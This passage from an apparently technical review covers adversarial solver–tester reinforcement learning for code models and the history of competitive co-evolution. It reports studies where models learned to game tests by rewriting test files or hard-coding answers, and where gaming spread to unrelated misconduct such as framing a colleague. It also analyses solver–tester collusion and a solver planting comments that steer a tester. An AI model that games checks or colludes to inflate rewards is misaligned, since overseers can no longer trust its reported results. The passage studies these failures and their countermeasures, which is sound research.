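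Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test file. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, gamed the tests, although no one had asked o4-mini to do so. They fine-tuned smaller models on this set and then trained them by GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to game the tests when trained by GRPO alone, then did so in more than 96% of their answers. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same training. Two of the eight models in the study learned to game the tests without any fine-tuning.

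The first stage resembles ACE's, which also fine-tunes on programs that pass a filter, so any trick that gets through becomes a training example. But ACE's solver can't edit its tests, and ACE repeats selection and fine-tuning instead of using GRPO. The experiment shows how a few bad examples can grow into a habit, but not how often this happens in ACE.

The behavior also carried over to another task. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests each and hid the other tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that stored the visible answers or returned fixed values rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models had learned to rewrite a test file, but they hard-coded answers on HumanEval, so the behavior that carried over was broader than one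 specific exploit.

This measurement calls for some caution because another language model decided which solutions were gamed, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial. The share can also rise because a model writes fewer honest solutions that pass, but that alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 4% to 41%, since honest passes would have to fall by about 94%.

The same study compared several countermeasures on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

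| Countermeasure | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that forbids changing the tests | gaming below 20% | correct answers fell to zero with the strict wording and settled near 40% with the milder one |
| Lower reward for gamed answers | gaming below 20% in training, and down from 38% to 15% on HumanEval | needs a detector that runs throughout training |
| Removing gamed examples before fine-tuning | gaming near zero, and about 78% correct answers, the best result | needs an exact check of every example, once |

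In Countdown-Code, the detector only needs to check whether a file has changed. Error masking leaves no such trace, so ACE would need a harder check. It could limit that check to the roughly 9,000 programs it selects in a round instead of running it on all 72,000 it generates.

Gaming may also affect how a model behaves outside coding. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems, with five runs per condition. The tests were deliberately incorrect, so honest programs would fail, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat. Runs that learned to game reached a gaming rate of about 100%, and the models then behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, such as one that gave them a chance to frame a colleague for wrongdoing. Runs that never learned to game, including controls with the loopholes closed, showed no such change. Telling the model during training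 that gaming was acceptable in this case prevented the wider change, but the model still gamed the tests.

This result comes from one model in a setting built to produce gaming. In similar experiments on other open models, the wider change was inconsistent or absent. The evidence that gaming spreads from one coding task to another is stronger than the evidence that it changes a model's general behavior.

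### Inputs that win without exposing a fault

ACE's adversary gains nothing by giving the solver easy inputs, because ACE labels an input undesirable if no program fails on it. Collusion is a greater danger when a tester can be rewarded for trivial tests. To prevent it, Wang and colleagues hid the candidate programs from the tester in their self-play baseline for Code-A1. But ACE's labelling still leaves its adversary at least four ways to win unfairly.

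| Type of input | Example | When ACE labels it desirable | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed | the first line announces five items and the second contains four | some programs rely on the announced number and others ignore it | the required format |
| Oversized | n = 10¹⁸ where the limit is 1,000,000 | some programs time out, if timeouts count as failures | the permitted range |
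| Unstable | an input that takes almost exactly the time allowed | some runs happen to finish and others don't | repeated runs |
| Near-copy | [3, 5] with n = 7, then with n = 8, then with n = 9 | program C crashes every time | the other inputs in the batch |

Huang and colleagues write that ACE discards inputs that break a problem's rules, but the only check they describe is whether every program crashes. That happens less often when the candidate programs read their input in more varied ways. As the masked version of C showed, a single program that tolerates an invalid input is enough to make that input desirable instead of discarded.

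An input can be short and still exceed a problem's limits. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, where n is at most 1,000,000, and the adversary submits 10¹⁸, which has only 19 digits. A program that adds the numbers one by one will time out, while one that uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 will finish at once, even though both are correct within the stated limit. If timeouts count as failures and no check catches the illegal value, ACE rewards the adversary for this input and lowers the first program's score. An input of 1,000,000, the largest allowed, would be a fair test of speed.

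These exploits are still inferred from the scoring rule, and there is much less evidence for them than there is on solvers. Huang and colleagues don't say how many invalid inputs got through or whether their number grew with training, and no rate is available for unstable inputs or near-copies.

### What an input validator needs to know

The usual remedy for malformed and oversized inputs is a *validator*, a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules. *AutoCode* (2025), which generates contest problems and tests, uses a validator to keep correct programs from failing on malformed data.

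*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) gives an example for a problem about a tree, a network in which exactly one path joins any two points. The validator has to check:

- that the number of points lies between 2 and 100,000
- that spaces and line breaks are where they should be
- that no connection joins a point to itself or appears twice
- that the connections form no loop and reach every point
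- that each value attached to a point lies between 1 and 10¹⁸
- that nothing follows the last value

It caught two invalid tests, one of which contained the value 0. A check of the format alone would have missed it.

A language model can write the validator from the problem statement, but the validator must then be checked. *CodeContests+* (2025) runs it on the problem's sample inputs and sends it back for revision if it rejects any. Since the samples are all legal, this can reveal a validator that is too strict but not one that has overlooked a rule. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests for both errors. It writes illegal inputs that the validator should reject and unusual legal ones that it should accept, then repairs the validator if it gets any wrong.

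Some rules are hard to check even with a perfect reading of the statement. A problem may guarantee that a network contains a route visiting every point exactly once, and checking that such a route exists can be harder than solving the problem. Shi and colleagues needed human experts for fewer than 5% of their cases, mostly difficult ones. At that rate, ACE's 4,500 problems would require fewer than 225 interventions, each needed only once. Other rules are missing from the statement. The counting problem never specifies whether the list may be empty, so no validator can determine whether program D should have to handle an empty list.

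Illegal inputs are common even where nobody rewards them. Shi and colleagues applied their validators to tests for 2,000 problems and found that only 71.41% of the CodeContests tests were legal. ACE takes its problems from CodeContests, so some of its ground-truth tests may also be illegal.

Removing illegal inputs can make a set of tests look weaker. On 1,000 problems from the CodeContests+ dataset, it lowered the share of wrong programs that the tests rejected from 82.18% to 82.08%, because a few of those programs had failed only on illegal inputs. The drop was tiny, but about 99.7% of the tests in that dataset were already legal. The effect could be much larger in a loop that rewards an adversary for every crash it causes.

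CodeHacker also counts an attack only if a trusted solution handles the input correctly. This guards against mistakes in the validator and supplies the expected output, so an attack can expose wrong answers as well as crashes. The drawback is that every problem needs a trusted solution. DeepSeek-V3.2 still broke 64.83% of a set of faulty programs that had passed weaker tests. An adversary can therefore find many failures under strict rules, although this one could read the program it was attacking and revise its attempts, which ACE's adversary can't do.

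### Unstable results and near-copies

A validator can't detect an unstable input, because the input may be legal. The result may vary because a program uses random numbers or finishes close to the time limit. Suppose all 16 candidates are the same program, and it times out on a certain input in 10% of runs. The chance that some copies fail and others succeed is about 81%, so ACE will usually count the input as separating good programs from bad ones, even though the programs are identical.

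Running everything three times and discarding any input with inconsistent results would catch this input more than 99% of the time. It would also raise the number of adversarial runs per round from about 1.2 million to 3.5 million and discard inputs that expose a real but intermittent fault, such as a program that fails only when its random choices turn out badly.

Near-copies are a problem because ACE labels each input separately. An adversary that has found one successful attack can submit 16 versions of it and collect 16 desirable labels. Near-copies can also distort the solver's training data. Suppose the counting problem does guarantee at least one item, and 12 of the 16 inputs are empty lists with different values of n. Program D, which is correct on every legal input, crashes on all 12. Its r_adv is at most 0.25, below ACE's minimum of 0.3, so it can't enter the training data. A single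 empty list among the 16 would have lowered its score by only 0.025 points.

ACE encourages variety by sampling at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but it doesn't reward variety. Sorting the inputs by type afterwards can't reveal near-copies within a type. Removing exact duplicates is easy but wouldn't catch the 12 empty lists, since n differs each time. A stricter rule could group inputs that crash the same programs and split one reward among them. This would discourage repetition but also penalize inputs that expose different faults in the same programs. Such overlaps would become common, since there are only 16 candidates and fewer crashes as the solver improves.

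## One model or two, and what the tester may see

ACE's adversary has to guess how programs will fail because it never reads them. A *white-box* tester reads a program before writing tests for it, while a *black-box* tester sees only the problem. Reading the program can help a lot. For example, the condition `x < n` in program B suggests testing a list that contains n. But Code-A1 argues that it is dangerous to let a model read programs it wrote, because the model could write trivial tests and the reward for passing them would offset the penalty for weak testing. A black-box tester avoids this but misses faults that are specific to one program, so Code-A1 uses two models.

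### When easy tests pay

Code-A1's own reward formulas show how collusion could pay. Let p be the share of new tests that a program passes, and v the share of tests that are valid, meaning that they run, don't repeat another test and predict the right output. In the simplest case, the solver earns p and the tester earns

αv + (1 − α)(1 − p)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much validity counts. The two rewards add up to

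αv + (1 − α) + αp

This sum rises with p, so easier tests increase the total whenever α is above zero. The next table shows the rewards for program B on two valid tests, with α set to 0.5, as in Code-A1.

| Test | Program B | Solver's reward | Tester's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 8, 4], n = 5, expected 2 | passes | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| [3, 8, 5], n = 5, expected 2 | fails | 0 | 1 | 1 |

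When the tester chooses the easy test, it loses half a point and the solver gains a full point. If the solver's reward has weight w in the sum, easier tests give a higher total when w is greater than 1 − α. At w = 1 − α, the gain and the loss cancel, so only validity can raise the total.

Collusion also requires the trainer to credit the test with this sum. That would happen if the model wrote a program and its tests in one response and received a single reward for both. If GRPO instead compares tests only with other tests, the hard test in the table gets a relative score of +1 and the easy one −1, so training makes the easy test less likely. Program B becomes more likely because it passed the easy test, but none of that credit goes to the test. Shared weights can therefore lead to collusion only if the trainer also mixes the rewards or a habit learned in one role carries over to the other.

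Normalizing the two roles' rewards together partially mixes them. Suppose all tests are valid and programs pass half of them. The solver's average reward is 0.5, the tester's is 0.75, and the pooled average is 0.625. A set of tests with a 70% pass rate earns 0.65. Separate normalization discourages this set because 0.65 is below the tester's own average, but pooled normalization encourages it because 0.65 is above the pooled average. *Dr. MAS* (2026) compared these choices on a search task with several agents, each with its own model. Pooled normalization did poorly, and giving each agent its own average and standard deviation worked best, so pooling can do harm even with separate models.

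Strictly opposed rewards remove the incentive in another way. If the solver earns p and the tester earns 1 − p, the sum is always 1, so crediting tests with the sum would provide no training signal. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that in GRPO, if the same output is scored for both players in one group, its rewards r and −r produce opposite updates that cancel exactly. The proof doesn't cover a solver and tester that write different texts and have separate groups. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains one model to play both sides of games with strictly opposed rewards, and it keeps a separate baseline for each role.

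Strict opposition gives the tester no reason to write valid tests. A similar problem arises in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), where a model writes difficult tasks for itself. The paper penalizes drift from the original model, partly to stop the task-writing role from producing meaningless text. Code-A1 uses the validity term instead.

### How Code-A1 works

Both of Code-A1's models start from the same version of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters. The tester is a verifier, and it first learns the test format by supervised fine-tuning. The two models then train together on 9,688 hard questions, each of which comes with a reference program. For each question, Code-A1 goes through five steps:

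1. The solver writes eight programs.
2. The tester reads each program and writes eight suites of five tests for it, or 64 suites in all.
3. The reference program runs every test input. Code-A1 discards repeats and inputs that cause an error. If only the predicted output is wrong, it substitutes the reference program's output and keeps the test, but the mistake still lowers the tester's validity score.
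4. Each program runs on the suites written for it and on stored tests that earlier programs failed.
5. GRPO updates both models.

The tester's prompt labels every program "Buggy Code", even a correct one. No valid test can expose a fault in a correct program, so the suites written for one differ mainly in validity. To save computing power, Code-A1 picks the one program of the eight whose suites earned the most varied rewards and trains the tester only on those suites. This tends to favour programs with faults that only some suites expose.

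The stored tests form the *Mistake Book*, which has a separate list for each question. A test enters the list when a program fails it. Each further failure adds one to the test's count and each pass subtracts one, and the test leaves the list when its count reaches zero. If h is the share of stored tests that a program passes, the rewards become

solver: (h + p) / 2

tester: αv + (1 − α)(h − p + 1) / 2

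A program that passes 60% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones earns the solver a reward of 0.5. If 80% of the new tests are valid, the tester earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The tester now scores well by writing tests harder than the stored ones. The sum of the two rewards still rises with p, but only half as fast as before.

The Mistake Book also makes targeted tests more widely useful, because a test written for one program's fault later runs on every new program for that question. But training covers the questions only three times, so the stored tests can affect at most two visits to each question.

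Wang and colleagues illustrate the tester's improvement with a problem that asks for every distinct triplet of numbers with a given sum. One program didn't skip repeated numbers after finding a triplet, but it still passed the ground-truth tests and the untrained tester's tests. After training, the tester wrote a test with the list [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] and a target of 0, for which the program returns the triplet [−2, 1, 1] twice.

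### What the comparison shows

Wang and colleagues compared Code-A1 with ordinary GRPO on ground-truth tests and with self-play by a single model, in which the tester saw only the question. The next table gives the average score on three coding benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Ground-truth tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| Self-play, black-box | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
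| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 does best at every size, but its lead over self-play is only 1.1, 1.5 and 0.3 points, and the paper gives no error bars. Code-A1 also generates eight times as many test suites per question as the self-play version, though both test each program against eight new suites.

A separate benchmark measured the tests themselves. In the next table, accuracy is the share of tests that are correct, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch. Wang and colleagues multiply the two to get an overall score. All figures are percentages for five tests.

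| Size | Accuracy, self-play | Accuracy, Code-A1 | Mutation score, self-play | Mutation score, Code-A1 | Overall, self-play | Overall, Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 23.39 | 27.05 | 28.91 | 26.41 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| 3B | 29.64 | 30.86 | 50.92 | 49.56 | 15.09 | 15.29 |
| 7B | 35.13 | 37.15 | 55.57 | 53.14 | 19.52 | 19.74 |

Both methods greatly improve on the untrained models, which score 3.63, 8.91 and 14.72 overall. Code-A1's small lead over self-play comes entirely from accuracy. With five tests, the self-play tester has the higher mutation score at every model size, although Code-A1 is supposed to be better at finding faults. Code-A1's mutation score is higher at 1.5B and 7B when only one test is used.

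The paper also compares Code-A1's 7B model, which scores 70.72%, with CURE's 14B model, which scores 68.05%. The difference is weak evidence about the training methods, because Code-A1 started from a model specialized in code that already scored 68.35%.

The ablations, all at 1.5B, are more informative.

| Version | Average coding score | Overall test score |
|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 7.14 |
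| Tester cannot read the program | 55.00 | 5.59 |
| No Mistake Book | 55.78 | 6.99 |
| Tester writes inputs only | 56.59 | 2.43 |

When the tester can't see the program, the two-model system scores 55.00, below the 55.88 of single-model self-play, and its tests are also worse. Separating the models therefore didn't help by itself, while giving the tester access added nearly two points. Wang and colleagues credit the gain to separation because they consider it necessary for safe access, but their experiments don't test whether it is. The next table shows the four possible combinations.

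| | Black-box tester | White-box tester |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 55.88 | not tested |
| Two models | 55.00 | 56.95 |

The collusion argument is about a single white-box model, but there is no result for one. If seeing the solver's code helped one model as much as it helped two, a single white-box model would score about 57.8 and beat Code-A1. If the collusion argument is right, it would score lower and its tests would become trivial. Wang and colleagues did not observe collusion because their self-play tester was black-box. To support the claim that it occurs, they cite Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who studied models that tamper with their own rewards, not a solver and tester that help each other.

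Trivial tests wouldn't prove collusion either. When Wang and colleagues set α to 1, so that only validity counted, the tester wrote trivial tests even though the solver was a separate model. At 0.5, switching from fully valid tests that the program passes to difficult ones increases the tester's reward only if the program fails a larger share of the difficult tests than the share that are invalid. A tester that often mispredicts difficult outputs may therefore choose easy inputs to increase its own reward. Setting α to 0 made the tester's output erratic, and its overall score fell to 3.94.

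When the tester stopped predicting outputs and wrote only inputs, as ACE's adversary does, the reference program supplied the answers. The solver scored 56.59, only 0.36 points below the full system. This suggests that an adversary can train a solver to give correct answers, not just to avoid crashes, as long as something reliable supplies the outputs. But the tester lost much of its ability to write complete tests.

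The live contest may also matter less than the quality of the tests. When Wang and colleagues used a trained Code-A1 tester to write a fixed set of tests and trained a new 1.5B solver on them, the solver scored 56.75, close to the full system's 56.95. With tests from an untrained tester, the score was 55.40. A developer could therefore get most of the solver's gain by training a tester once and reusing its tests, though training that tester would still require the live contest.

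Removing the Mistake Book lowered the solver's score by 1.2 points on average. Wang and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, since without the stored tests nothing checks whether old faults have returned.

### Risks of access that two models don't remove

Konstantinou and colleagues found that reading a faulty program can mislead a verifier. Code-A1 limits this problem because the reference program corrects wrong predictions, but a loop without a trusted program lacks this protection.

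The solver can also influence a tester that reads its code, for example by adding a comment that recommends [3, 8, 4] as the most important test. If the tester followed this advice, the solver would earn more reward, and training would favour such comments. The tester would lose reward and might learn to ignore them, but until then this could happen as easily with two separate models as with one. Removing comments before the tester reads the program would help, although variable names could also mislead it. The Code-A1 paper doesn't report any such behaviour.

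Some testers can write arbitrary test code instead of just an input and an output. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a test could pass or fail a program based on a pseudo-random number computed from the program's text. The tester could then choose the pass rate, and the solver couldn't raise it by writing better code. Code-A1's format prevents this because each test is one function call with one expected answer.

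### White-box testing in a single model

TCS, a later system introduced in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trains one model as both solver and white-box tester. It avoids the incentive to collude by scoring programs only on the dataset's tests, so the solver gets no reward for passing an easy generated test.

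TCS trains the tester in two stages. In the first, a test earns a reward of 1 if its output matches that of a reference program and it doesn't copy an example from the problem. In the second, the tester receives a program that failed at least one of the dataset's tests, and its own test must also make that program fail. The faulty programs come from the solver's recent attempts, so the tester trains on current mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that starting with the second stage gave almost no rewards for a long time, because the model rarely wrote a correct test that also made the program fail.

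The next table compares the incentives in these systems.

| System | Weights | Tester reads the program | Generated tests affect the solver's reward or selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | one backbone, two adapters | no | yes |
| Sol-Ver | one model | no, when predicting outputs | yes |
| CURE | one model | no | no |
| TCS | one model | yes | no |
| Code-A1's self-play version | one model | no | yes |
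| Code-A1 | two models | yes | yes |

None of them combines a single model, a white-box tester and a solver reward based on generated tests. Sol-Ver comes close in that it rewards agreement in both roles and never penalizes an easy test. Lin and colleagues formally define its verifier as seeing the program, but in practice the model predicts each output from the problem and the input. After three rounds, its tests let through slightly fewer faulty programs than at the start, so a reward that favours easy tests doesn't immediately make the tests trivial.

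Wei and colleagues' system, SSR, is another close case. One 32-billion-parameter model inserts a bug into a software project, with full access to the code, and then makes eight attempts to repair it. When some attempts succeed and others fail, the bug-writing role earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share that succeed, and each repair attempt earns 2s − 1 on average. Adding these two rewards gives 0.2s, which only slightly favours easy bugs. Adding the bug-writing reward to the rewards for all eight attempts gives 14.2s − 7, which strongly favours easy bugs. The total therefore depends on how many attempts one counts, which is another reason to ask which reward the trainer credits to which text.

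SSR improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Performance barely changed when Wei and colleagues removed the repair results from the bug-writing reward and checked only whether bugs were valid, so opposed rewards were not what kept the bugs useful. The prompt mattered more, since a plain request for bugs produced trivial one-line changes, while instructions to remove larger pieces of code worked better. SSR doesn't settle what a tester should see, however, because its bug-writing role acts before there are any repair attempts to read.

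*EvolveCoder* (2026) gives its tester even more information, including several candidate programs and their execution results, and then requires discriminating tests. Such a rule would directly exclude trivial tests, whether the loop used one model or two.

### What sharing weights gains and costs

A single model may get better at one role by practicing the other. For example, a model that has learned to look for lists that contain n may be less likely to write program B. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) makes the same argument for a model that writes and solves optimization problems. The best evidence for code comes from Xu and colleagues, who trained a 1.5B model on programs only, on tests only, or on both. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks for a single program and for the one that the model's own tests picked from several.

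| Training | TACO, one program | TACO, chosen | LiveCodeBench, one program | LiveCodeBench, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.63 | 5.78 | 14.38 | 22.00 |
| Programs only | 11.16 | 11.92 | 18.53 | 21.05 |
| Tests only | 7.85 | 15.35 | 15.95 | 23.26 |
| Both | 12.31 | 20.52 | 20.63 | 27.47 |

Training the model only to write tests made it better at writing programs, by 2.2 points on TACO and 1.6 on LiveCodeBench. Joint training also beat training on programs alone, even though both ran for 450 steps and the joint run split its examples between the two tasks. Transfer in the other direction was small. After training only on programs, the model gained less than three points on either benchmark by using its own tests to choose among programs.

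SSR's results are less encouraging about transfer between the two roles. Training the model only to write bugs made it worse at repairing them. Training it only on repairs also did worse than self-play, but the repair-only runs used bugs saved from earlier training, so self-play's advantage may come from its fresh supply of bugs instead of from shared skills.

The memory saved by using one model is a more certain gain. SPIRAL uses one set of weights for both players to save memory and to make the opponent improve along with the player. Code-A1 has to train two full models and splits its eight GPUs equally between them.

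The drawback of sharing one model is that the roles may need different weights. *MAS-OPD* (2026) trained separate coder and tester models and then swapped their roles. Accuracy fell. Swapping the roles of untrained models did no harm, so training had made the two models specialists. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compared one shared adapter with two separate ones for a model that searches for information and writes answers. The shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate ones overtook it and kept extending their lead.

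*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for cooperating roles in mathematics and code. Separate adapters learned faster than a shared model in nearly every case and usually reached a higher peak. On code, however, they were clearly ahead only when one role wrote answers and the other evaluated them, and only in the two smaller models. In mathematics, sharing worked less well partly because the roles' outputs differed in length. The trainer averaged each output's loss over its tokens, so every token in a 50-token verdict counted ten times as much as one in a 500-token solution, and the role with short outputs dominated the updates. Reweighting the roles removed most of the difference in speed, so slow learning in a shared model doesn't necessarily mean that the roles' goals conflict. With separate adapters, accuracy sometimes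 declined after its peak.

These tasks were cooperative, with one run per setting, and opposed roles may interfere more. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) also compared shared and specialized models, including in a coder-tester loop. Zeng and colleagues note that the better choice there depended on the task and model size.

Huang and colleagues chose separate adapters for ACE, a compromise between one shared model and two full ones. The adapters need far less memory than two full models, but they lose the transfer that Xu and colleagues found when both roles trained the same weights.

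## How the contest stalls, forgets or collapses

Even when neither role cheats, a solver and a tester can stop improving each other. Researchers encountered this problem decades ago in simulated evolution, which starts from many candidate solutions, keeps those that score best, and produces the next generation by altering and recombining them. In *competitive co-evolution*, two populations evolve together, and each candidate's score depends on its performance against the other population.

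### When nearly every program passes

A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the items in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, looked for short networks that sort any 16 items. A method from 1962 needed 65 steps, and the best network known in 1990 needed 60.

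In the first version, 65,536 networks evolved for up to 5,000 generations and earned points for the test lists they sorted correctly. The best network had 65 steps. Hillis found that after a few generations almost every surviving network passed most of the tests, so the scores did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones. This is a *loss of gradient*, in which the candidates still differ but their test scores no longer reflect the difference. The same happens to programs A and B in the counting problem when no list contains an item equal to n.

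Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, and it scored a point for every list that its opponent failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it multiplied, which stopped a good but imperfect design from taking over. The best network now had 61 steps, and each network needed only a few tests per generation. According to Hillis, runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he reports only the best result for each method.

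Sorting networks are also unusually easy to check. Anyone can see whether a list is in order, and a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every other list as well. Testing a 16-item network on all 65,536 such lists therefore proves it correct, while most programs have no finite set of tests that can do this.

The gradient can also disappear when the tests are too hard. If every program fails every test, the execution table is all zeros, and the solver learns as little as it would from all ones. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) addresses this by making parasites less virulent, so that a parasite no longer earns the highest score by beating every opponent. Its experiments, in a simple model and on sorting networks, suggest that this helps.

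### Programs evolved against unit tests

Arcuri and Yao (2007), in *Coevolving Programs and Unit Tests from their Specification*, applied the same idea to ordinary programs. Programs earned points by passing tests, and tests earned points by making programs fail. The first version handled four small problems. Arcuri and Yao (2014), in *Co-evolutionary automatic programming for software development*, extended the work to seven problems, including sorting a list and classifying triangles. The system checked each output against a formal specification, so nobody had to write expected outputs by hand.

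Arcuri (2009), in *Automatic Software Generation and Improvement Through Search Based Techniques*, shows why the tests have to change during the search. The program in the example should return 0 if three lengths don't form a triangle, 1 if all the sides differ, 2 if exactly two are equal and 3 if all are equal. This one-line program knows nothing about triangles:

```python
def classify(a, b, c):
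    return a + b - c
```

It nevertheless passes four tests that cover all four classes:

| Lengths | Correct answer | a + b − c |
|---|---|---|
| 5, −2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 9, 9, 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |

A fifth test with lengths 6, 8 and 5 would expose the faulty program, which returns 9 when the answer should be 1. If the four tests never change, nothing prompts the search to continue.

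Arcuri also found a way to restore some of the lost gradient. A test that every program passes normally scores zero, but Arcuri instead scores a test that a program passes as k/(1 + d), where k is a constant and d measures how far the program was from violating the specification. Suppose a result must not exceed 100. With both of the method's constants set to 1, a test that produces 60 scores about 0.02 and one that produces 95 scores about 0.14. The tests can therefore evolve towards the limit before any program crosses it. An execution table of zeros and ones doesn't record how close a program came to failing a test.

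The full study covered 13 combinations of a problem and a set of building blocks. Arcuri ran each combination 100 times with each of three ways of choosing tests, for a total of 3,900 runs. The runs produced at least one correct program for each of the seven problems, but none for four of the 13 combinations. Sorting, for instance, succeeded only when Arcuri supplied a finished routine for swapping or ordering two items. The search can therefore stall even when a reliable answer key shows exactly which programs are wrong, if no small change to the current programs makes them noticeably better.

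### Forgetting and cycling

*Forgetting* can happen when the tester is rewarded for exposing the solver's current faults, because it gets no reward for testing for old ones. Suppose the solver has learned to write `x <= n` every time. Lists that contain n no longer make any program fail, so training steers the tester away from them. The tests then no longer distinguish program A from program B, and the solver can drift back to `x < n` without losing reward.

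In *cycling*, the two sides keep returning to strategies they had abandoned. Take another faulty program for the counting problem:

```python
def count_e(items, n):
    return sum(1 for x in items if x < n + 1)
```

Program E is right for whole numbers, but it counts 5.5 as being at most 5. It fails where B passes and passes where B fails:

| Program | [3, 8, 5], n = 5, expected 2 | [3, 5.5], n = 5, expected 1 |
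|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the tester writes only one kind of test at a time and always gives the correct expected output. Lists that contain n push the solver from B to E. The tester then scores higher with fractions, which push the solver back to B, and the cycle repeats. The solver may never reach A, because one of the wrong programs, B or E, always passes the current kind of test. If both kinds stay in use, only A passes.

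The usual remedy is to keep old opponents. In the 1990s, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a *hall of fame*, which pits new candidates against the best opponents of earlier generations as well as current ones. Arcuri kept an archive of 40 tests alongside a changing set of 60, and Code-A1's Mistake Book serves the same purpose. An archive requires extra runs, and it preserves bad tests along with good ones. A stored test with a wrong expected output keeps penalizing correct programs until somebody removes it.

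A developer can't detect a cycle from success rates during training. In the example, the tester wins after each of its moves and the solver wins after each of its replies, as also happens in a healthy contest. To tell the two apart, the developer has to save programs and tests from several stages and run the new programs on the old tests.

A contest can also stabilize while both sides are still weak. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with* (2025) credits Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack with describing in 1998 a stable state in which both sides stop innovating. Sklar, Blair and Pollack warned of the same outcome for software tutors that learn while they teach. They treated teaching as a game between teacher and student, which can settle into a poor equilibrium, for instance through collusion.

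A solver and a verifier could stall if the verifier writes only easy tests because it often mispredicts the outputs of hard ones. The solver then gains nothing from handling hard cases, since they are never tested. This might explain ACE's plateau, though simpler explanations fit its accuracy curves equally well.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) draws on work by the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs to list four ways an arms race can end: one side eliminates the other, one side reaches its best possible strategy, both get stuck at a local optimum, or they cycle forever. All but the second can leave both sides short of their best strategies, so competition alone does not guarantee progress.

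### Rewarding tasks of middling difficulty

Several newer systems try to prevent a loss of gradient by rewarding the model for tasks that it can solve only some of the time. In these systems, a *proposer* writes tasks and an *answerer* attempts them. (The original papers call the second role a solver, although it often predicts a program's output instead of writing a program.)

The reason for this reward is that, under GRPO, a group of answers that all succeed or all fail teaches the model nothing. Suppose each attempt independently succeeds with probability q. A group of n answers then contains both successes and failures with probability

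1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

Absolute Zero (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to both propose and solve tasks built from Python programs. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), the proposer earns 1 − s for a task, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, but it earns no such reward if all attempts succeed or all fail.

At first sight, this formula favours the hardest tasks that anyone solves at all. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns 0.875 and one solved four times earns 0.5. But a very hard task will usually have no successes and earn nothing. Averaged over many tasks with the same q, and counting excluded tasks as zero, the reward from k attempts is

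(1 − q) − (1 − q)ᵏ

The first term is the average of 1 − s, and the second removes the tasks that no attempt solved. With eight attempts, the difference between the two terms peaks when q is about 26%.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of 16 with both outcomes | Average proposer reward, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 81% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 99% | 0.65 |
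| 50% | over 99.9% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

The reward thus discourages tasks that teach nothing, and it is higher for hard tasks than for easy ones even when both give the answerer the same number of useful groups. Raising the number of attempts from eight to 16 moves the peak from 26% to about 17%.

A middling success rate doesn't prove that a task is worth learning. If a program prints 0 or 1 at random and each attempt is checked against a fresh run, an answerer that always says 0 will be right about half the time. That success rate would make the task look ideal, although there is nothing to learn from it.

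### Rewarding tasks that point in a useful direction

Two tasks with the same success rate can also exercise different skills. *CompassPlay*, released in September 2026, replaces Absolute Zero's reward with an estimate of whether training on a task would help with a chosen set of reference problems.

The estimate uses gradients. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does, and its gradient lists how strongly that number responds to each of the model's parameters. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Let g be the gradient for the new task, computed from a verified solution, and let g_ref be the gradient for the reference problems. If training takes a small step of size η on the new task, the reference loss falls by about

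η⟨g, g_ref⟩

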